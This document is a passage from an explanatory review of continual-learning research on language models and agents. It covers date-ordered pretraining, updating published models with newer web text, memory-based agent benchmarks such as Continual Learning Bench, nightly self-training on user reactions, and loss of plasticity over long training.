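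On general language tasks, the model trained in date order lagged behind the shuffled one for half of training and then caught up. The delay seems to come partly from the lower quality of the older text. Fabre and colleagues took the version trained up to 2021 and ran its last training phase, in which the learning rate falls, on text from 2024 instead of 2021. Its general score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. Older text may also contribute to TiC-LM's remaining gap on general tasks, since a quarter of the tokens in its longest runs come from May 2013.

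The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text order, because the shuffled model existed before the project began and its text covers different years. KairosQA also leans towards sport and awards and towards well-known subjects, because Fabre and colleagues kept only the most popular fifth. Even within that group, the model's written answers scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half.

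*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes another series of dated models, trained on web text in date order, with a checkpoint released for the end of each year up to December 2024. The smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 170 billion tokens, and the larger has 4 billion and was trained on a trillion. The researchers also removed references to later events from the fine-tuning data. This matters for studies of forgetting because a single instruction that mentions a later event can make a model seem to have learned more in pretraining than it did.

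*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate model from scratch on each period. To answer a dated question, the system combines the models trained on text from that time or earlier. Adding a model for a new period leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so they cannot forget anything. The design shares the drawbacks of using a separate module for each data set.

### Updating published models with newer text

TiC-LM and the date-ordered models all start from scratch, but most developers who want a more current model start from one that someone else pretrained. Öncel and colleagues took six open models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on Common Crawl text from after each model's cutoff. This text ran from March 2024 to June 2025 for five of the models and began in August 2024 for the sixth, Gemma 3. They tested the models with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that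 generates true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from daily news, and separated the questions from before and after each model's cutoff.

Scores on newer events rose in five of the six models, and so did scores on older events, contrary to what we would expect from research on catastrophic forgetting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.043 for newer events and 0.027 for older ones.

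Öncel and colleagues attribute the second gain mainly to the text. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the dumps they used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest had been crawled before, though their content may have changed. Training on the new dumps therefore unintentionally replays a good deal of old text. The collection's creators kept the duplicates on purpose because they had found that removing them across dumps made the data worse. TiC-LM draws on the same archive, so its runs "without replay" probably contain some hidden replay as well, and a stream with no repeated pages would probably cause more forgetting.

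Many answers also changed from wrong to right (gained) or from right to wrong (lost), which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of true-or-false questions in each group for each model.

| Model | Older events, gained (%) | Older events, lost (%) | Newer events, gained (%) | Newer events, lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
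| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

Models that gained more also lost more. Across 191 combinations of model, learning rate and other settings, the best-fitting line was:

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 percentage points

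A model that gains 10% of the questions would lose 8.5%, and one that gains 20% would lose 14.5%. Below a gain of about 6%, the predicted loss exceeds the gain. Öncel and colleagues interpreted the slope to mean that a model loses about 0.6 old answers for each additional new one it learns, and they found no setting that avoided this loss.

Chance could account for a good part of this movement. Öncel and colleagues count every changed answer, without the correction for lucky guesses that Harmon and colleagues used. Under the correction formula, a model that scores 60% on true-or-false questions both before and after an update would change 16% of its answers from right to wrong by luck alone, and another 16% from wrong to right. The losses in the table are about that size, so they are weak evidence that the models lost facts.

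The true-or-false gains are also odd because accuracy, averaged over the six models, rose more on older events (5.4 points) than on newer ones (4.6 points). If the models had mainly learned about new events, the newer questions should have gained more. Perhaps the update changed how the models respond to true-or-false questions, whatever they know about the event. The multiple-choice results look more like learning about new events, with an average gain of 4.1 points on newer events and only 0.5 on older ones. Two models lost accuracy on the older multiple-choice questions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by 2.6 points and Gemma 3 by 1.0.

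The average over 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value in every model. The largest loss on a single task was 0.06, on a common-sense test, in the OLMo 2 family, which also had some of the largest gains on news questions. Models that had seen fewer pretraining tokens per parameter tended to learn more from the update, though the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did not fit the trend. The trend agrees with the finding by Marek and colleagues that long pretraining uses up a model's spare capacity, but six models that also differ in design and data are not enough to establish it.

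Öncel and colleagues also found that 6 billion tokens of selected, high-quality educational text worked about as well as a broader 40 billion, and that most of the improvement came in the first third of training. LoRA matched full training when its added matrices were large enough. In Gemma 3, scores on dated facts peaked at a moderate learning rate and then collapsed, while scores on general tasks kept rising at learning rates about ten times higher. A developer who chose the learning rate using only general tasks could therefore damage the model's memory for facts without noticing.

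All these results come from a single update covering at most 16 months. If each further update made a model forget as many old answers as the first, losses could accumulate over a decade of updates, but hidden replay might also keep restoring the forgotten answers. TiC-LM has 114 steps, so it could be used to test which happens, but its models are smaller and trained from scratch.

Öncel and colleagues gave two of their updated models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, the same supervised fine-tuning as the originals, and the updated versions still did better on the news questions. Direct preference optimisation then improved the updated OLMo 2 further but slightly lowered the score of the updated Llama 3.1. It made almost no difference to either original model.

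## Tests of models that learn while in use

The benchmarks described so far all test models whose parameters change. A deployed system can also learn while its parameters stay fixed, because its behaviour depends on the text it receives with each request. This matters most for agents, systems that use a language model to work through a task step by step, for example by running database queries or editing files.

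The simplest way to let a model learn from earlier tasks is to keep the record of them in its context, the text it processes before it answers. The context has a maximum length, so developers have to cut or summarise a long record. Alternatively, an agent can write notes and read them before the next task, or separate software can store facts from past tasks and add the few that best match the new task to the context.

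New learning cannot interfere with a model's parameters if they are fixed, but the system can still forget. A summary can leave information out, or a search can fail to find it. The system can also wrongly apply a rule from one kind of task to another, or fail to revise information, for example by continuing to query a database table under its old name after someone has renamed it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fuller memory store or a better score on one task is therefore not enough to show continual learning. The gain also has to survive delay and interference, stay open to revision and carry over to new tasks.

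### Forgetting with fixed parameters

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured such forgetting in an agent built on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agent worked through sequences of 100 to 200 tasks in blocks of 50, with one kind of task per block. After each block, the researchers tested the agent on held-out tasks of every kind in the sequence.

The study compared three ways of learning. ReasoningBank stores lessons from finished tasks and inserts the one that best matches the current task into the prompt. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions the agent uses for every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the notes and the program that controls the agent, and it keeps an edit only if accuracy on the current kind of task improves.

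One sequence contained two conflicting kinds of request. In the first 50 tasks, users left out details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next 50, the requests were complete and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. The table compares accuracy on incomplete requests with the agent's starting accuracy of 53.8%.

| Method | Change right after the incomplete requests (points) | Change after the complete requests (points) |
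|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 |

GEPA lost most of its gain because later tasks overwrote the shared instructions. ReasoningBank lost some of its gain because the two kinds of request look alike, so its search returned lessons from the wrong kind. Meta-Harness kept its gain but ended 2 points below its starting accuracy on complete requests.

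Learning can also harm performance on tasks the agent has not yet seen. In a sequence of three databases, GEPA's accuracy on the last one had fallen an average of 3 points below its starting level before the agent began working on it.

Averaged over four sequences, the agents' final accuracy still rose by 3.7 points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that methods with more freedom to edit are less stable. Their results only partly support this, because Meta-Harness has the most freedom but lost the least in two sequences. Its check on each edit may have protected it.

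### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents improve with experience on longer and more varied work. They built six tasks, each a sequence of problems with a shared structure that the agent has to discover. They did not reuse questions from existing benchmarks, which a strong model could answer without learning anything along the way. Two or three specialists in each task's field reviewed it for realism.

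| Task | Problems in the sequence | What the agent can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Software repair | 19 bug reports | The layout and test commands of a code repository | A second repository replaces the first after nine reports |
| Disease studies | 20 data sets | Which patient traits predict survival | Every fourth data set brings a new study with its own column names |
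| Database questions | 40 questions | What the obscure column names mean and how prices are stored | Tables and formats change after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed betting habits | The opponent changes four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates by product and city | The agent sees a different store's sales each year |

The sequences contain 301 problems in total, each taking up to 40 steps. A different benchmark with almost the same name tests whether a model can reason from new knowledge in its prompt, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* entry.

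A high score on these tasks does not prove that an agent learned, since a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before every problem:

gain = reward with memory − reward of the same system without memory

To compare tasks, they divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

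On the database task, a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 permitted queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 22.1 out of 40 with its memory and 8.2 without it. The 13.9-point gain was 43.6% of the 31.8 points it could have gained.

The team tested several kinds of memory. Full context keeps the whole record of earlier problems. With Notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keep one long conversation and summarise it when it grows too long.

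The table shows the leaderboard, as of late November 2026, of *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark that the company Snorkel AI helped build. The reward column compares each system with GPT-5.4 without memory, so a negative figure means the system did worse.

| Memory | Model | Normalized reward (%) | Normalized gain (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 30 |
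| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 39 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 14 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | 15.5 | 8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 27 |
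| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 8.1 | 13 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6 | 3.6 | 15 |

Even the best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context beats dedicated memory systems. This is true for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for the highest-scoring systems, but not for every model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Notepad beat full context on both scores. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the larger gain but the lower reward, because its baseline without memory was lower. In the original paper, the 95% margin for GPT-5.4 with full context was ±9.1 points, which is larger than most of these differences. The scores have changed since then, with the reward for Opus 4.7 rising from 10.2% to 18.3%. The results are stronger evidence that dedicated memory gave no reliable advantage than that it did harm.

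*SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing agents over simulated days and weeks, also found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. Its developers argue for evaluating the model, its memory and the controlling software together.

Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that sequences of tens of problems are shorter than the longest real deployments. The short sequences probably help full context, which keeps everything only as long as the record fits in the context window. The leaderboard doesn't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Snorkel AI lists on other benchmarks.

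### How stored experience goes wrong

Memory sometimes made a system worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with Notepad. Habits it formed against one opponent may have hurt its play against the next, though Asawa and colleagues do not identify the cause.

In the sales task, one agent overreacted to its latest feedback, giving it more weight than everything it had seen about long-run demand. After one forecast scored 0.945, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After that forecast scored 0.936, it predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580.

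Another agent failed to use what it had stored. Before the fifteenth disease study, it had seen data on family history and cognitive tests. The fifteenth study did not record these traits, so the agent needed its earlier evidence to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups. Instead, it treated those groups as irrelevant and gave them all the same estimates, which scored almost nothing.

Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the system has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on all other problems. They found almost no stability for ACE or for GPT-5.4 with full context. But the stability score is bound to be small, because few problems count towards it and it is weighted by their number. In poker it covers 5 of the 120 hands, including the opening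 hand, when there is no experience to use. It also measures whether old knowledge helps in new conditions, not whether the system can still do the old task.

### Sequences with something to reuse

Memory can help an agent only if earlier tasks contain something that later ones need. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters using two kinds of task sequence in coding, online research and language reasoning. Controlled sequences are designed so that later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while naive sequences don't guarantee any reuse.

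The naive sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs learned. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often improved performance little and sometimes lowered it. The team also built MemProbe, a memory system that filters out unreliable experience, then stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills.

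A benchmark that chains unrelated tasks can therefore make every memory system look equally useless. The controlled sequences have the opposite weakness, because they guarantee that experience will be useful. Real work probably falls between the two, and a system that does well on controlled sequences still has to recognise when its experience does not apply.

*ContinualSkillBench* also uses linked tasks, with 100 in each of five domains, ordered from easiest to hardest. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the gain varied greatly between models and domains.

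### New domains and changing facts

The studies above mostly compare forms of stored text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares stored text with training under the same protocol. It distinguishes change in space, when a model is used in a new domain, from change in time, when the task stays the same but the world changes. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters: the prompt-based methods GEPA and ACE, supervised fine-tuning, two methods based on self-distillation (SDFT and SDPO), reinforcement learning with GRPO, and two methods that compress the context.

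The team trained the model on three new domains in sequence, with 500 examples each of tool use, financial questions and biology. GEPA improved accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three domains.

To test changing facts, the team compared four snapshots of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 to 1 February 2026 and extracted facts that had changed. Each update used 500 changed facts, and the team tested for forgetting on a separate set of unchanged facts. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

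GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 after the last update, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The optimiser tested its prompts only on changed facts, so it did not penalise prompts that lowered the score on unchanged ones. SDFT struggled to learn the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only training method that could improve on changed facts without losing unchanged ones. Its score averaged 1.6 points above the original model's and was 6.2 points above it at the second update.

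Reinforcement learning therefore had the best balance of the training methods, though the gain was small and GEPA learned more of the new facts. The SDFT result also shows that a method that is stable when domains change can be unstable when facts change. The team used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the new model towards its old answers. This may partly explain SDFT's difficulty, since Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught new facts very successfully with a teacher that had the relevant article in its prompt.

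To test gradual change, the team trained models on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, in order, to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after publication. Accuracy was about 50% before training. With SDFT, it stayed at 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones. With GRPO, it fell on both because the reward was too noisy. The 62% is weak evidence because only one future year remained to test on by the end of the sequence.

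The team also tested chains of actions in a simulated Gmail account, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model completed no chain longer than one step before supervised fine-tuning. Afterward, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step ones. All the other results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the methods might rank differently on larger models.

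Scores on changed facts don't show whether a model can use them. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, introduces ImprintBench for this purpose. Its software generates fresh questions about news events, changes to open-source programming libraries and users' evolving preferences. Suppose a library replaces one function with another. The benchmark's six kinds of question would then test whether a model can:

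- give the new function's name (acquisition)
- stop recommending the old one (temporal update)
- understand "the function that replaced it" (referential resolution)
- combine the change with other knowledge (multi-hop reasoning)
- use the new function when a request for code does not mention the change (implicit relevance)
- recognise that it knows nothing about a later release (boundary awareness)

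Retrieval-based and training-based methods both failed in systematic ways. Unlike tests that only check recall of the new fact, ImprintBench can detect when a system stores an update but does not act on it.

### Training every night on users' reactions

A deployed model can also train on its own work, but it needs a way to select which attempts to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. At night, it trained a small LoRA module on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with the 150 most recent training examples. Kongsilp ran 127 trials, lasting from 14 days to a year.

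Most trials used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy what a user asks for. The score is the average quality of the purchases, from 0 to 100, on 50 held-out tasks. The first experiment was meant to have five trials per judge, but one that relied on the model's own assessment crashed early.

| What decided which attempts to train on | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
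| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own assessment | 27.0 |
| The model's own assessment, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

On day 7, models that trained on their own assessments averaged 55, close to the 62 averaged by models trained on true outcomes. A one-week test would have missed most of the decline. Kongsilp then ran the version that also used the user's words for a full year. Five trials peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, returned to their starting score of 15 by day 14, and finished the year at 5. One trial that used true outcomes scored 64 on day 14 and 61 on day 365. Neither halving the learning rate every four days nor freezing older LoRA modules stopped the decline over two weeks.

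The skill that the model gained and then sometimes lost was simply making a purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the tasks. After training on true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but the quality of its purchases did not improve. When performance collapsed in a trial, the model had mostly stopped buying.

Kongsilp next trained a separate model to read users' reactions and kept it frozen throughout each trial. One version mistook polite messages such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of its five trials fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night of training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five trials scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but 9 to 22 on day 60. In these trials, at most 10% of the attempts used for training were failures, but there were only about two usable attempts a day,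 compared with 20 or more when training used true outcomes. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome version to two attempts a day to test whether having so few caused the decline.

Across 97 of the 14-day trials, those with a larger share of failed attempts in their training data tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can only produce failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all trials started from about the same level. Of the 20 trials with a separate reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those had final scores between 0 and 3.

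Users' reactions were even less reliable when users could not see the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers often thanked the agent for changes it never made, and 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

Training on true outcomes also lowered this model's overall success rate, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. Replay could not prevent this drop, because the stored examples contained nothing about telephone support. With three trials per condition and 20 to 40 test tasks in each field, smaller changes could be noise.

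All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. Models that did not train on true outcomes also got a second try at failed WebShop tasks and trained on pairs of good and bad attempts. The choice of judge therefore may not explain the whole gap. Larger models may also assess their own work better.

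## What counts as a realistic time span

Researchers call very different tests "long". A fine-tuning benchmark named Long Sequence has 15 tasks, and Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, used 1,000 training examples for each. CLEAR covers a decade in ten updates, and TiC-LM covers eleven years in 114. At least five quantities are involved:

- the calendar span, which is the period the data cover
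- the horizon, which is the number of successive updates
- the amount of training in each update
- the amount of change in the data from one update to the next
- the delay between training on something and being tested on it

The period covered, the number of updates, and the amount of data per update can each change while the others stay the same. *To Retain or to Adapt?* uses the 100-class version of CLEAR as ten yearly tasks of about 109,000 images each. It covers the same decade in the same number of updates as the 11-class version, but each update has about 33 times as many images.

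| | CL-Gym | CLEAR (11 classes) | TiC-LM | Continual Learning Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar span | None | 2004 to 2014, of which seven years have labels | May 2013 to July 2024 | No common calendar; bug reports span at most a year per code repository |
| Updates | 2 to 20 tasks | 10 | 114 | 12 to 120 problems |
| Training per update | 2,500 images in Split CIFAR-100 | 2,310 or 3,300 images | 110 billion tokens, then 1 or 2.9 billion | One problem of up to 40 steps, with fixed parameters |
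| Change between updates | Slight for rotated digits, abrupt for new classes or scrambled pixels | Small and gradual | Mostly gradual, faster in some subjects | Little for a while, then sudden |
| Delay before the test | Up to 19 tasks | None, or one bucket of 7 to 12 months; about six years at most | Anything up to eleven years, forwards or backwards | The next problem; up to 45 hands before a poker opponent returns |

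The amount of training per update gets little attention, although it affects which settings work. Li and colleagues found that the best peak learning rate for monthly updates was 30 times lower than the one they used for the first month. Earlier studies with two to seven large updates had recommended raising the rate back to near its initial peak. Li and colleagues think their result differs because their updates are smaller and more frequent.

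The amount of change is the hardest quantity to compare because the four benchmarks have no common unit for it. It is also easy to mistake a change in what the learner sees for a change in the world. In the radio task of Continual Learning Bench, the 13 channels stay the same and the only change is that more of them become active, so Asawa and colleagues describe the drift as epistemic. Similarly, the growth rates in the furniture task never change, but the agent sees a different store each year. Both tasks test whether an agent can combine partial views, which is a different skill from replacing outdated knowledge.

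### Cases that separate the quantities

Li and colleagues took a model pretrained on data from May 2013 and trained it on the other 113 months all at once, which gave the run a calendar span of eleven years but a horizon of one. Its score on 22 general language tasks rose from 48.5 to 49.9. The best of the 440-billion-token runs that trained month by month reached 50.1. Repeated runs of one method varied by about 0.3, so the gap is probably noise, and the number of steps made little difference on this measure. But the one-step run can hardly test forgetting between months, because every batch can contain text from any of them and no month comes last.

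A fact that changes and then changes back causes a different problem. Suppose a minister leaves office in 2023 and returns in 2025. A model last trained in 2022 will name the right person in 2025, so a test that compares only those two years shows no change. A model updated yearly has to learn the successor's name and then relearn the original one. Its score on the 2022 questions would recover after the last update even if it had kept nothing from 2022, because the new text contains the old answer. A tester therefore needs questions from the years in between, and has to add up the changes from year to year instead of comparing only 2022 with 2025.

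In the poker task in Continual Learning Bench, some opponents leave and later return. An opponent who calls every bet plays the first 20 hands, leaves, and comes back at hand 51. A loose, aggressive opponent leaves after hand 50 and comes back at hand 96. Asawa and colleagues designed these returns to test whether the agent remembers an opponent and adapts faster the second time.

For a sudden event, how soon the test follows matters far more than how long a period the benchmark covers. The database task in the same benchmark changes all at once after question 20, when a new price column appears alongside the old one, a new column for verified purchases is only 70% filled, and 30% of one table's timestamps disappear. Answers based on old knowledge still look reasonable, so the mistakes are hard to notice. Monthly updates cannot show how a system behaves in the first week after such a change.

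Lin and colleagues argue that abrupt changes are unnatural and may make continual learning harder than it needs to be, since the world tends to change smoothly. Laptops' appearance does change this way. Their examples of abrupt change include scrambled pixels and classes that vanish when the next ones arrive. But some abrupt changes are natural, such as an election result or a database migration. Unlike scrambled pixels, these changes leave most of what the learner knew still true.

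### Time measured by how far the model moves

Dates and step counts both describe what happens outside the model. Feng and colleagues instead measure time by the size of the model's parameter updates. They wanted to schedule replay like human revision, which people space out because memory fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The usual schedule is to revise after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. Days don't change a model, and a fixed number of training steps can change it a lot or a little, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

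Their clock adds up the length of every step the parameters take:

model time = sum over steps of √(sum of squared parameter changes)

One "day" is the model time that passes in the first 24 steps of a new task. The system stores 2% of each earlier task's data and replays stored examples when model time reaches 1 day, 2 days, 4 days and so on. Model time restarts with each task. During replay, a penalty also pulls the parameters towards their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when recent steps are larger than the first 24, and weaker when they are smaller.

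Feng and colleagues tested the FOREVER method on three sequences of language tasks. The table shows average final scores for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. VBM is an earlier replay method that also follows the forgetting curve.

| Method | Standard CL, 5 tasks (%) | Long Sequence, 15 tasks (%) | SuperNI, 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
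| VBM | 71.5 | 68.1 | 41.3 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

FOREVER beat the best earlier method by about a point on each sequence. Only part of its lead over fixed-interval replay comes from the new clock. In one task order on SuperNI, FOREVER scored 42.5, compared with 41.3 for a version that counted training steps, 40.9 with evenly spaced replays, and 39.9 without the adaptive pull. The two clocks also gave similar schedules. The "7-day" replay came between steps 140 and 180, depending on the task, compared with step 168 on a clock with a fixed 24-step day.

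The clock is flawed as a general measure of time because it adds up the distance parameters travel, so moving away and coming back counts as much as moving the same distance in one direction. It also counts steady pushes and random drift equally, although Luo and colleagues found that they affect old knowledge at very different speeds. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that update size is only an indirect sign of forgetting. Still, when two runs use different learning rates, update size is a better measure of training per update than a step count.

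### A hundred updates on unchanging data

There is some evidence that a long series of updates can harm a network even when the data never change and nothing new arrives to overwrite the old. The network can gradually lose plasticity, becoming worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers what it learned before.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this with ImageNet photographs in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Each task was to tell two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. The classes form about half a million pairs, enough for a very long sequence of tasks of similar difficulty. They scored each network only on the task it had just learned. Since the tasks do not get harder, a falling score means the network is learning less well.

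The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. Well-tuned networks typically improved at first and declined only later, so a test with ten or twenty tasks could have shown improvement and missed the decline.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time until it had all 100. They kept the old classes in the training data so that forgetting would not affect the result. At each stage they compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. A researcher who stopped at 40 classes would probably have recommended continued training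 over retraining.

They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using proximal policy optimisation. With constant floor friction, the robot improved for about 3 million time steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. This comes close to a long run on unchanging data, but the robot's data did change, because the data it collected depended on its own behaviour.

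Networks seem to lose plasticity partly because many of their units become nearly inactive. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random starting values. It prevented the loss of plasticity in their image experiments. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, but some standard techniques, including the Adam training algorithm, made the loss worse.

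These networks were all small, and none processed language. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a similar test on language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

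At first, the larger models became better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped. Every model eventually got worse at it. The two smallest declined straight after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters declined after the seventh. The effect is fairly small, and differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid it, so the researchers estimated its start only from tests made after certain languages. They fitted this formula:

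tasks before plasticity starts to fall ≈ 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The agreement is encouraging, but a billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the fit has some clear outliers.

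If the formula holds at 3 billion parameters, the decline would start at about 4.5 trillion tokens. TiC-LM's longest runs use 440 billion, about a tenth of that. Its 114 updates are many for the field, but they are probably too small to show a loss of plasticity.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, so that the data did not change. After every 5 billion tokens, they tested how well the models learned Vietnamese, and all three eventually got worse at it. The model with 27 million parameters fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages arrived one at a time. Change in the data seems to speed up the loss, but the loss occurs without it. The researchers measured inactive units, growing weights and attention that had become too narrow or too diffuse, and none of these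 explained the decline in every model.

### A learner smaller than its world

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity study, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to doubt that any fixed span is enough. Their "big world hypothesis" is that, in many problems, the learner is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The learner cannot hold the best solution, even in principle, so it must keep revising an approximate one to suit its current circumstances. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls this "tracking". Javed and Sutton expect the hypothesis to remain true as computers improve, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

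This would change what counts as a good score. A learner with limited capacity should drop knowledge it is unlikely to need, but an average over all past periods counts that as forgetting. The natural test would be performance on current data over an open-ended stream. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing synthetic tests fall short of this, partly because their data change in unnatural ways.

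*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the opposing "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying description of reality. If so, a sufficiently broad training run might prepare a model for new situations without further learning. The model would still lack later facts, such as who won next month's election, although a developer could supply them in the prompt. There is no decisive test of either hypothesis yet, and the big world hypothesis looks more plausible for a small model on a phone than for a system with trillions of parameters.

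On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they measured whether networks could still learn, and the CIFAR-100 experiment deliberately avoided forgetting by keeping the old classes in the training data.

### How often laboratories update their models

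The time spans that developers work with are partly public. Anthropic publishes release dates and training cutoffs on pages such as *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff, and AWS's page of the same name gives its launch and earliest retirement dates on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The table counts months from the end of the cutoff month.

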